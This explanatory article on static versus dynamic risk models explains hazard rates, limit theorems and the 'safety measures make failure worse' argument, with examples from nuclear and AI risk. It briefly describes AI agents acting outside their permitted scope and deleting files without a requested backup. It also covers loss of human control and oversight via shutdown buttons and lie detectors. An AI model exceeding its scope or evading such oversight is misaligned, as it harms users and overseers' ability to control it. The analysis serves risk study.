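# Static and dynamic models in AI risk analysis

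## What static and dynamic risk models are

A risk model is a simplified account of how something could go wrong and how likely it is. In artificial intelligence (AI), the failure could range from one AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions) overstepping its permissions to humans permanently losing control of AI. The probabilities are fixed in a static model, but in a dynamic model they can change with time, earlier events, or what people do about the risk. Two models can therefore start with the same probability but produce very different estimates later.

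Suppose the chance of some disaster is 1 percent every year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 99 percent. The chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of disaster within the century is about 63 percent. Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and shrinks each year by a hundredth of its value, to 0.99 percent, then 0.9801 percent, and so on. The chance of disaster within the century is then about 47 percent.

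| Years elapsed | Disaster by then, constant 1 percent | Disaster by then, shrinking chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 39% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 47% |
| 200 | 87% | 58% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% |

The total risk is nearly the same in both models for the first decade. After that, it approaches certainty if the chance stays constant, but levels off a little above 63 percent if the chance shrinks over time.

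Both kinds of model appear in arguments about nuclear war. Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, likened deterrence to Russian roulette with a trigger pull every day. With one bullet in 600 chambers, the player has only about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month, but the extra chambers only delay the death. On this view, halving the arsenals just adds chambers, and the only remedy is to put down the gun. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) objects to such arguments and quotes a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year, and people cut it each year to 80 percent of the previous year's level, the chance that nuclear war ever happens is 5 percent.

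### Trials, hazards and survival

A trial is one occasion on which a failure could occur, such as an action, the release of a new system, or a year. The probability of failure on one trial is the error rate, written ε. Modelers choose what to count as a trial, and an error rate per action is very different from an error rate per year. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017), a NASA note on reliability, illustrates the difference with two car parts. A starter solenoid works or fails each time the driver turns the key, so engineers count its failures per attempt. A tire fails after some period of use, so they count its failures per hour or per mile.

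The usual measure for things like the tire is the hazard rate, the chance of failure in the next unit of time given that none has occurred yet. In the constant example, the hazard rate in the hundredth year is still 1 percent, but this assumes that the disaster has not happened in the first 99 years. The chance, as seen from today, that it happens in exactly the hundredth year is under 0.4 percent, because it will probably have happened sooner.

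The survival probability is the chance that no failure has occurred by a given time. The essay *Survivorship curves and existential risk* uses the methods of life tables to plot it as a curve for humanity as a whole. Under a constant hazard, the curve falls exponentially and the process is memoryless, meaning that the expected time remaining never changes. At 1 percent a year, the average wait for a failure is about a century, even after eighty years without one.

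Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of failure in that period is 1 − e^(−H). If the period is divided into very short slices, the chance of surviving each slice is 1 minus a tiny hazard, which is almost exactly e raised to minus that hazard. Multiplying these chances together adds the exponents, so the chance of surviving the whole period is e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how fast AI companies should advance, gives an example with a catastrophe hazard of 0.01 a month. After twelve months H is 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe during the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it hasn't happened already.

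Counting separate trials and adding up a continuous hazard give nearly the same answer when the probabilities are small. Adams calculates the risk of a "100-year flood" both ways. Ten yearly trials at 1 percent give a 9.6 percent chance of at least one flood in a decade, and a continuous rate of one flood per hundred years gives 9.5 percent. In the example of the century, the cumulative hazard H is about 1 with the constant chance and about 0.64 with the shrinking one, which is why the resulting probabilities are 63 and 47 percent.

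A further assumption is that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability of failure on another. Applying an error rate from a few trials to all the rest, regardless of how the earlier ones went, requires independence or something close to it. Multiplying survival chances does not, as long as each chance already accounts for survival so far. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents working side by side. If each of ten agents has a 10 percent chance of acting outside its permitted scope and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 65 percent. If either all the agents exceed their scope or none do, perhaps because they share a model or face the same hard task, the chance is 10 percent. If the relationship between the runs is unknown, Bouke's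 bounds allow anything from 10 to 100 percent.

A failure is absorbing if the process cannot return to its earlier state afterward. A flood is not absorbing, because a town can rebuild and flood again. In Bouke's model, an agent makes repeated attempts until it completes the task, stops safely or escapes its scope. Each of these outcomes ends the run for good, though the operators may be able to clean up and start another. Gan's catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is absorbing for everyone. The same formula gives the probability of the flood and of the catastrophe, but only the flood can happen a second time.

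### Static, dynamic and conditional models

In a static model, probabilities do not change with time, past events or anyone's response, even if the trials happen one after another. In a dynamic model, probabilities depend on at least one of these factors. The model contains feedback if outcomes or estimates of risk change later probabilities, for example because a near miss leads to new rules.

Economists draw a similar distinction. *Statics and Dynamics in Economic Theory* (Frisch, 1992), a translation of a 1929 article, proposes a test in which each observation of a market is written on its own card. If shuffling the cards makes no difference to the analysis, the analysis is static, and if their order matters, it is dynamic. Frisch insisted that the words describe only the method of analysis, not the phenomenon, so a changing market can be analyzed statically, whether or not that is a good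 idea.

The same test applies to risk. If the yearly chance of disaster is constant, reordering the hundred yearly chances changes nothing. If the chance shrinks over time, reordering can change the probability of reaching year thirty, but not the probability of surviving the whole century, because that is the product of all hundred yearly survival probabilities, and a product is the same in any order. With feedback, nobody can list the yearly chances in advance and reorder them, because the chance in year ten depends on what happened in the first nine years.

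A conditional model shows what would follow if all its assumptions were true, without establishing whether they are. Both static and dynamic models can be conditional. The 63 percent figure follows from assuming a 1 percent chance each year, a period of a hundred years and no change during that time, but it is not evidence for any of those assumptions. Bouke derives the largest number of attempts an agent may have before its chance of escape exceeds a chosen limit, and describes the result as a bound "conditional on that model" and not a guarantee.

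*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model that counts hazard only during the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at nearly everything. The model assumes the danger is over when the takeoff ends, for instance because an expert-level AI still under control could help make its successors safe. The paper states this assumption openly, so readers who expect the danger to last longer can dispute it directly. The model's baseline probability of catastrophe without any slowdown is 75 percent, a starting value matched to the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

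### Three things that "static" can mean

The word covers several kinds of model, and a complaint that fits one of them can miss another.

Simio's *Kinds of Simulation*, a textbook chapter, calls a simulation static if the passage of time plays no active part in it. Its simplest example is the throw of two dice. In the AI risk counterpart, an analyst lists the steps leading to catastrophe, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. Some estimates of P(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it, come from such lists. Basic fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how small failures combine into a large one, are also static. Nothing in a static model changes over time, so any deadline has to come from the question the model is used to answer.

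Other models include time but hold the rates constant. Hellman's revolver and the 100-year flood are examples, as is what philosophers call the Simple Model. *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing human extinction, attributes it to the philosopher Toby Ord. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the expected value is four times that of the present century. At 0.1 percent, it is nearly a thousand times. Simio's definition also counts a model like this as static, because the passage of time changes nothing in it.

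Other models have rates that change on a schedule. *High risk, low reward* describes one called the "time of perils", in which risk is high for some number of centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent after that, the expected value of the future is about 640 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20 percent. Garwin's calculation has the same form, and so does the shrinking chance in the table. These models are dynamic under the definition given here because their probabilities depend on time. They lack feedback, since nothing in them responds to events, so some readers would still call them static. The Strategist describes feedback when it compares human affairs to loaded dice, arguing that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely during the Cuban missile crisis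 the year before.

Nuclear engineers define the terms differently. In *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, an opinion paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Siu uses "dynamic" for a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that simulates how a plant behaves and how an accident develops over time. A conventional PRA, which some engineers call static, also accounts for time, but analysts work out timings separately, such as how fast a fire grows or how long a crew has to restore power, and build them into the assessment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Research* describes the difference as explicit versus implicit treatment of time.

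Siu also warns that "dynamic" can be read to mean that somebody keeps the assessment up to date. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a similar sense when it calls for AI risk modeling to be "dynamic and iterative", with revisions after each round of tests and incidents. Updating is valuable, but it does not determine what the model contains. A model is still static if an analyst revises its risk estimate every January, say from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, but each time projects the new figure unchanged over a century.

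### Why the difference matters for AI

AI developers replace their systems quickly. Google released four Gemini Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the research group Epoch AI's capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay in first place of about seven weeks. Older models can remain in service for a long time after losing the lead. But a year of trials with "the best available AI" would involve several different systems, and an error rate measured on the first may not apply to the last.

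People also respond, and their actions can raise or lower the risk. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system, while stronger systems raise the hazard and speed up the research that produces their successors. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan notes nobody has measured in units of hazard. A dynamic model can therefore give a higher risk than a static one. If the 1 percent chance in the opening example had grown by a hundredth of its value each year instead of shrinking, the risk over the century would have been 82 percent.

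Some AI failures may be irreversible, which limits what responses can achieve. After a recoverable failure, operators can study what happened, fix it and count how often it recurs. After an irreversible, or "absorbing", failure they can do none of this, so they have to learn beforehand from near misses and smaller accidents. They also have to learn early enough, because a steep fall in the hazard ten years from now does not reduce the risk over the next nine years.

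### Who uses these models

Philosophers use these models mostly to ask what reducing a risk is worth, as with the Simple Model. Risk engineers use them to judge whether a reactor or a spacecraft is safe enough to operate, and which part to improve first. Touzet and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which developers would model the paths from a source of danger to actual harm and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Regulators would then compare the results with limits set in advance. Economists are more interested in trade-offs. Gan, for example, asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on how long AI development is delayed.

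Forecasters mainly want the probability of an event by a given date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The project also covers much smaller losses, which people can observe and from which they may learn something about the larger ones. Harford doubts that trading P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He quotes one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. A 10 percent chance over ten years is equally consistent with a constant hazard of about 1 percent a year and with nine years of little risk and one very dangerous year.

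## What follows from a fixed error rate and unlimited trials

If every trial carries the same nonzero chance of failure and the trials never stop, a failure will happen eventually, however small the chance. Hellman's revolver example relies on this result: adding chambers delays the death but does not prevent it. Some philosophers also use the result to argue that safety measures make an inevitable failure worse. The result can hold even if the trials influence one another and the rate varies, but a rate that stays above zero does not always guarantee failure.

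### The basic calculation

A single trial with error rate ε passes without failure with probability 1 − ε. If the trials are independent, n of them in a row pass with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

Each trial multiplies the survival probability by 1 − ε, which is less than 1. Because 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), the survival probability after n trials is at most e^(−εn), which approaches 0 as n grows. The probability of failure therefore approaches 1.

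The average wait for the first failure, m, can be calculated from the error rate, ε. The first trial always takes place, and with probability 1 − ε it passes and the wait starts over. So m = 1 + (1 − ε)m, which gives m = 1/ε. With an error rate of 0.001, the average wait is 1,000 trials. A few very long runs pull this average up, so half of all sequences have failed by trial 693, and 63 percent by trial 1,000.

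To find how many trials it takes to reach a chosen probability of failure q, set 1 − (1 − ε)^n equal to q and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001, the probability of at least one error reaches 95 percent after about 2,994 trials and 99 percent after about 4,603. When ε is small, the 95 percent point is close to 3/ε trials, so a system with a tenth of the error rate takes about ten times as many trials to reach it, or 29,956 for ε = 0.0001.

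"Certain" here means having probability 1. An endless run of passes is still conceivable, just as a coin could come up heads forever, but its probability is zero in standard probability theory. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, in which an eventual tails is "a near certainty, but not guaranteed". The two approaches give the same results for any finite number of trials.

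### Trials that depend on one another

The formula multiplies the same number n times, but using it as a lower bound on the risk does not require independent trials. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that overlook a safety instruction given many turns earlier, for example by deleting a file without first making the backup the user asked for. It counts a trial each time the agent has an opportunity to break the instruction, rather than at each turn of the conversation. Suppose that as long as the agent has not yet broken the instruction, the chance that it does so at the next opportunity is at least ε, whatever has happened before. Each opportunity then multiplies the survival probability by at most 1 − ε, so the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

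Without that proviso, the conclusion may not hold. For example, if one coin toss at the start decides whether a system fails on every trial or on none, then before the toss each trial has a 50 percent chance of failure. The chance of never failing is also 50 percent, no matter how many trials follow. Once the system has passed its first trial, the chance of failure on the second is zero.

Steel (2014), in *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, proves a result under a still weaker condition. It requires only that, whenever no failure has occurred yet, the chance of a later failure is at least a fixed positive number δ. This condition can hold even if the next thousand trials are perfectly safe.

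The proof is short. Let p_n be the probability that a failure has occurred by trial n, and P the probability that one ever occurs. By trial n, either a failure has already occurred or the chance of a later one is at least δ, so

P ≥ p_n + δ(1 − p_n).

This holds for every n. As n grows, p_n rises toward P, because any failure that ever happens happens at some finite trial. In the limit, then,

P ≥ P + δ(1 − P).

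Subtracting P from both sides leaves 0 ≥ δ(1 − P). Since δ is positive and P cannot exceed 1, P must equal 1.

Steel compares the lemma to Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will. The lemma applies even to some very mild dangers. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of disaster in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and no danger in between. The dangerous years never run out, so disaster is certain to happen eventually. But the probability that it has happened doesn't pass one half until the 69th dangerous year, about 300 billion billion years from now.

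The lemma's condition is also stronger than it seems. If the probability of eventual failure, P, is less than 1, then the chance of a later failure after n safe trials is (P − p_n)/(1 − p_n), which shrinks to zero as p_n approaches P. The remaining risk is therefore either 100 percent from the start or fades to zero as safe trials accumulate, so it cannot stay at 10 percent forever. Anyone who accepts that "there will always be at least a 10 percent chance of an eventual catastrophe" has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that the catastrophe is certain. An argument of this kind has to defend that premise, because the conclusion follows from it mathematically.

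### Rates that change over time

If trials are independent and their failure rates vary but never equal 1, eventual failure is certain exactly when the rates sum to infinity. This follows from the two Borel-Cantelli lemmas. With probability 1, only finitely many failures occur if the sum is finite, and infinitely many occur if the sum is infinite and the trials are independent.

If the failure rates have an infinite sum, the probability of surviving n trials falls to zero as n grows, because it is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n rates. If the sum is finite, the rates from some trial onward add up to less than one half. The chance of any failure from that trial on is at most the sum of those rates, so the process has a better than even chance of surviving all the remaining trials. It also has some chance of surviving the finite number of trials before that point, and multiplying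 these two positive probabilities gives a positive probability of never failing.

If the rate falls by a constant proportion each period, the rates add up to the starting rate divided by that proportion. The shrinking chance in the opening example starts at 1 percent and loses a hundredth of its value each year, so its sum is 0.01 divided by 0.01, or 1, and the chance of never failing is about e^(−1), or 37 percent. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which the risk of extinction starts at 1 percent per century and falls by a tenth each century. The sum is 0.1, and humanity has a 90.46 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Ord describes the total as a risk budget for the whole future.

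Now suppose the rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They also fall toward zero, but their sum is infinite. The survival probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and multiplying them cancels nearly everything:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

After 99 trials the chance of having survived is 1 percent, and it keeps shrinking to zero. Steel gives the same example but starts the sequence at 1, which, read literally, makes the accident certain in the first year. If the sequence starts at 1/2, the average time until failure is infinite, even though failure is certain to happen eventually. This is because the average is the sum of the chances of still surviving after 0, 1, 2 and more trials, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, and that sum grows without limit.

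A falling error rate can therefore avoid eventual failure only if it falls fast enough, and a short record may not show whether it does. The table compares three yearly rates that all start at 1 percent.

| Years elapsed | Failure by then, constant 1 percent | Failure by then, rates 1/100, 1/101, 1/102… | Failure by then, rate falling by a hundredth of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
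| 100 | 63% | 50% | 47% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |
| No end | 100% | 100% | 63% |

In the second year, the two falling rates are 0.9901 percent and 0.9900 percent. No realistic amount of data from the first decade could distinguish them, and the risk over a century differs by only about three percentage points. But the first rate makes eventual failure certain, while the second leaves a 37 percent chance of permanent safety. The difference arises in the distant future, because the first rate falls by a smaller and smaller proportion each year.

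Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) found a similar division in *The Probability of Nuclear War*. If people cut the yearly probability of war by a constant proportion, the probability that war eventually occurs stays below 1, whatever the starting value. It goes to 1 if they make no cuts, or if the proportion itself decreases at a constant rate. For example, if the first cut is 20 percent and each later cut is half as large as the one before, the yearly probability keeps falling but levels off at about 65 percent of its starting value, so war is still certain in the end.

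For dependent trials, the test has to use the hazard rate on each trial. Shen and colleagues show that failure is certain, even without independence, if this hazard always stays above the terms of some sequence with an infinite sum. They also give an example in which the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every trial carries some risk, but the hazards sum to only 1, and the chance of never failing is about 29 percent. Steel quotes an exact test by the mathematician F. Thomas Bruss, which checks for failure at a series of chosen times instead of after every trial. Eventual failure is certain if and only if the times can be chosen so that the chances of failure between consecutive checks, given none before, add up to infinity or one of them equals 1.

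### The conditions that have to hold together

The simple argument for inevitable failure depends on four conditions:

- The error rate stays above some fixed positive number.
- The trials never end.
- One failure is enough, and nobody can undo it.
- Nobody responds in a way that changes later rates.

These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary, as the slowly falling rates in the table show. Dropping each condition in turn shows how much it contributes.

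If the error rate has no positive minimum, whether failure is eventually certain depends on how quickly the rate falls. If a 1 percent yearly rate halves every year, the total risk over all time is about 2 percent. If it instead stops halving at one in a million, failure is eventually certain, although the risk over the first century is still about 2 percent. Shen and colleagues point out that the rate can also drop to zero if the system enters a state from which it provably cannot reach the failure. Measurements are needed to determine whether the error rates of real AI systems have a positive minimum, because theorems about limits cannot settle this.

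Even with a fixed error rate, the total risk can stay low if the trials end soon enough. With an error rate of 0.001 per trial and only 100 trials, the probability of failure is 9.5 percent. *What is existential security* makes the same point on a larger scale. If the yearly risk of existential catastrophe stayed at one in 100 trillion and the last stars died in a trillion years, the total risk until then would be about 1 percent.

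Before turning to the revolver, Hellman describes a gambler who bets a dollar on a coin toss and doubles the bet after every loss. The gambler is bound to win eventually, and the first win leaves a profit of one dollar. Hellman notes that this works only with unlimited money. A gambler with $1,023 can afford ten bets and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all of them. That small chance of a large loss exactly cancels the likely gain. The certainty of winning, like the certainty of death with the revolver, depends on the game never stopping.

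A process with no maximum number of trials can still be likely to end before it fails, even if nobody knows when it will end. Suppose the error rate is 0.001 per trial, and after each safe trial there is a 1 percent chance that the work is finished and the process stops for good. The chance of a failure before the process stops is then about 9 percent.

Suppose a disaster requires k failures, perhaps because each one destroys one of several backups that nobody replaces. With a constant error rate and independent trials, the disaster is still certain to happen eventually, but the average wait is k times as long as when one failure is enough. For an error rate of ε = 0.001, requiring three failures instead of one reduces the chance of disaster within 1,000 trials from 63 to 8 percent, and the chance reaches 95 percent after about 6,300 trials.

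If each success resets the count, the failures have to come in a row, and the wait becomes far longer. The probability that any k successive trials all fail is ε^k, which is tiny but fixed, so the disaster remains certain. For two failures in a row at ε = 0.001, the average wait is 1,001,000 trials. After 2,994 trials, the chance of at least one failure is 95 percent, but the chance of two in a row is about 0.3 percent. These calculations assume that the failures are independent. If the first failure makes the second likely, the reset offers much less protection.

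Resetting can also remove the certainty when failure rates fall from trial to trial. With rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, single failures keep happening forever, but the chances of failing on two successive trials are 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1/2. So the probability of ever seeing two failures in a row is at most 50 percent.

Animal populations are a natural example of this kind of process, because one death does not cause extinction and births can restore the numbers. Jagers assumes in a population model that the next change always has at least a fixed positive chance of being a death, whatever has happened before. Under the model's other assumptions, all such populations die out. For example, if a population can never exceed 50 animals, a run of at most 50 deaths would wipe it out from any size, and the probability of such a run never falls below some positive minimum.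 Steel's lemma then makes extinction certain. A population with no upper limit may survive by growing, because a larger population takes a longer run of deaths to wipe out, so its chance of extinction can shrink toward zero.

If people can repair the damage from a failure, the probability of at least one failure may not be very informative. In 10,000 trials at an error rate of 0.001, that probability is over 99.9 percent. It is more useful to know that there will be about ten failures and how much damage each will do.

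The comparison with loaded dice in The Strategist is a good objection to a fixed rate, but disaster can still be certain when people respond to near misses. Suppose each trial has a 0.1 percent chance of disaster and a 1 percent chance of a near miss, and after every near miss people make changes that halve both chances. The risk per trial keeps falling, but disaster is still certain eventually. However low the rates get, another near miss or a disaster will happen at some point, and there is always a 1 in 11 chance that it is a disaster. The changes do delay disaster considerably. There is a 39 percent chance of reaching the tenth near miss without a disaster, and reaching it takes about 93,000 trials on average.

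If the changes instead halve only the chance of disaster, and near misses stay as common, the chance that the next event is the disaster falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21, then 1 in 41, and so on. There is then about an 82 percent chance that the disaster never happens. People keep learning from near misses at the same rate as the danger falls, whereas in the other model each improvement also makes near misses rarer, so people learn more slowly as the risk declines.

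### What the limit implies for a decade

Constant yearly failure rates of 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent all make failure certain in the limit, but over ten years they give failure probabilities of 9.6 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Short-term risk can be much higher in a model where failure is not inevitable. If the chance of failure is 1/2 on the first trial, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, there is a 29 percent chance of never failing, but a 71 percent chance of failing within the first ten trials.

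Arguments about nuclear war have often blurred this difference. The Strategist, setting out the case for abolition, says that a 1 percent chance of war in the next 40 years grows to 99 percent after 8,000 years. The formula gives 87 percent after 8,000 years, or 200 periods of 40 years, and takes more than 18,000 years to reach 99 percent. Both figures assume that the risk stays the same for thousands of years, and The Strategist doubts that nuclear war will still be among humanity's most pressing concerns by then.

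Hellman writes that many small daily chances make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century. The limit theorem does not imply that time frame. For war to be 95 percent likely within a hundred years, the yearly chance would have to be about 3 percent, and evidence for that number has to come from studying crises, accidents and false alarms.

In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow set a much shorter deadline in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. He also called it a certainty that, without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Snow gave no yearly figure, but a 95 percent chance within ten years would require a yearly chance of about 26 percent.

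## The argument that safety measures make an inevitable failure worse

If a failure is certain to come eventually, a measure that only delays it can do harm, because the system that fails may be much more powerful by then. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) use this idea to argue against some AI safety work. They accept that AI could destroy humanity. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd, and ask readers which premise they would reject. The abstract of Cappelen and colleagues' 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* limits the claim to "certain AI safety measures".

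### The doomed climber

An onlooker watches a rock climber start up a cliff and is certain that she will fall before she finishes. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but she would still eventually fall. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up may kill her, so the onlooker should refuse to give her the chalk.

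In the AI version, the height of the climber becomes the power of AI, and the chalk becomes a safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues first state the argument with certainties throughout and then relax most of them. There might be spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff, for example, so that some high falls do less damage than some low ones. The argument needs only that higher falls are worse on average. The relaxed version has four premises:

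- Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
- Getting Worse: the higher the expected power of AI at its first failure, the worse the expected state of the world.
- Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with the safety measure than without it.
- Common Decency: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

A "failure" here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues say that other definitions would also work, but that the choice is delicate.

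The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilizing a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time, and locking a front door doesn't help anyone develop more powerful methods of burglary. Maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger airplanes and therefore to deadlier crashes, but Cappelen and colleagues think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this harm. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety.

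### What each premise contributes

Suppose the power of AI grows by one unit a year, and a failure does harm equal to AI's power at the time, so a first failure in year 7 does 7 units of harm. If the hazard is 10 percent a year and the danger never ends, the average wait for the first failure is 10 years, and the expected harm is 10 units. All the argument's premises hold in this example, and a safety measure that halves the hazard to 5 percent doubles the average wait to 20 years and the expected harm to 20 units.

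Now suppose the danger ends after 20 years. The chance that the first failure comes in year t is ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). Multiplying this by the harm, t, and adding up the first 20 years gives an expected harm of

[1 − (1 − ε)^20]/ε − 20(1 − ε)^20.

This is about 6.4 for a hazard of 10 percent and about 5.7 for 5 percent, so the same measure now reduces the expected harm. Only the Certain Failure premise has changed. The chance of any failure is 88 percent without the measure and 64 percent with it. Failures that do happen still come later with the measure, in year 8.8 on average instead of year 7.2, and still do more harm, but the measure prevents enough failures to outweigh this.

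The measure reduces expected harm if the danger lasts up to 24 years and increases it if the danger lasts 25 years or more. The conclusion therefore requires failure to be likely enough, though it need not be certain. If the danger lasts 25 years, the chance of failure is 93 percent without the measure and 72 percent with it.

Changing the other premises also removes the conclusion:

| Change to the example | Expected harm without the measure | Expected harm with the measure | Premise that fails |
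|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | None |
| Danger ends after 20 years | 6.4 | 5.7 | Certain Failure |
| Every failure does 10 units of harm | 10 | 10 | Getting Worse |
| Measure also slows the growth of AI's power to a quarter of its pace | 10 | 5 | Comparison |

A ceiling on harm does not by itself defeat the argument. If harm grows for ten years and then stays at 10 units, the measure still raises the expected harm, from 6.5 to 8.0. Cappelen and colleagues allow for such a ceiling in the climber example, since a fall cannot get worse once it is fatal. They say the argument then applies up to the height at which a fall might kill.

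Common Decency is the step from what people expect to what they should do. Some moral philosophers reject it as a general rule, because a person may have promised to do something that will make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues think rejecting it would be a desperate way to avoid the argument's conclusion, and the objection about promises does seem to have little to do with AI safety.

### Three reasons to expect failure

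The theorem about unlimited trials supports Certain Failure only if the hazard adds up without limit, so the argument needs a reason to think it does. Cappelen and colleagues offer three, each of which amounts to a claim about the hazard rate over time.

Cappelen and colleagues call the first one bottlenecking. Every safety mechanism depends at some point on fallible things, such as the people who write the safety code, the regulators who set the rules, or the device that cuts the power. They think there is a realistic cap on how reliable these can be. Such a cap would give the hazard rate a positive floor, and failure would then be certain if the danger never ended.

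Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept that no single technique can be arbitrarily reliable, but answer that developers can combine several. Relying on one technique that fails with probability 1 percent leaves a 1 percent risk of disaster. Using ten techniques that each fail with probability 10 percent leaves a risk of one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and any one technique is enough to prevent disaster. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, however, the risk is still 10 percent.

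A limit on the reliability of each layer therefore does not set the same limit for the whole system. The system is limited by the weaknesses its layers share. If one event in a million would disable all ten layers at once, adding an eleventh with the same weakness cannot bring the risk below one in a million. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques (methods for giving AI systems the intended goals or behavior) and tentatively conclude that many of their failure modes overlap, though the techniques also differ notably. Even independent layers leave some risk, but at one in ten billion a year, that risk would take about 100 million years to add up to 1 percent.

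The perfection barrier is the claim that safety gets harder to improve the better it already is. Cappelen and colleagues compare it to darts. If the bullseye takes up a tenth of the target, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the central tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't require this precision. On this view, each further reduction in the hazard takes more work than the one before, while the harm from a failure keeps growing.

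Progress can slow without making failure certain. Suppose the yearly hazard is 1 percent for ten years and then halves at each new stage. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before (0.5 percent for 20 years, 0.25 percent for 40), every stage adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard and eventual failure is certain. If each stage lasts only one and a half times as long as the one before, the stages add 0.1, 0.075, 0.056 and so on, which total 0.4. The chance of never failing is then about 67 percent, even though each halving takes longer to arrive than the last. The darts comparison makes it plausible that improvements slow down, but the argument also depends on how much they slow down.

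Equilibrium fluctuation is a reply to the hope that powerful AI will itself help to keep AI safe. Even if protection and danger grow together and stay evenly matched on average, the balance will vary, and danger will sometimes exceed protection. Cappelen and colleagues imagine Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both getting stronger. Superman may usually be stronger, but one lapse is enough for a disaster, and the later it comes, the worse it is. In this case, the hazard is low most of the time but spikes repeatedly.

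Spikes that never stop coming make failure certain unless they shrink quickly enough. The outcome also depends on whether protection tends to grow faster than the danger. Suppose protection starts five steps ahead, and each year its lead grows or shrinks by one step. If the lead is equally likely to grow or shrink, it is certain to disappear eventually. If it grows with probability 60 percent, the chance that it ever disappears is (0.4/0.6)^5, or about 13 percent. The comparison with Superman therefore works if protection and danger are evenly matched, but a steady advantage for protection could be enough to avoid the disaster.

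### Oversight over thousands of years

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the same considerations for a different purpose in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), which describes several ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. In the one they call oversight, some AI systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable these systems. The tools might include a shutdown button that always works and lie detectors that look for conflicts between a model's output and its internal representation of the truth.

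*AI Survival Stories* considers a period of a few thousand years, which is much more demanding than a few decades. To have a 95 percent chance of surviving 3,000 years, humanity would have to keep the yearly hazard down to about 1 in 58,000. The paper uses "perfection barrier" for this very high standard, whereas the climber paper uses the term for the growing difficulty of each improvement. Bottlenecks make it doubtful that overseers can meet the standard, and fluctuation makes it doubtful that they can keep meeting it, since each new capability may bring a period in which the existing safeguards don't work.

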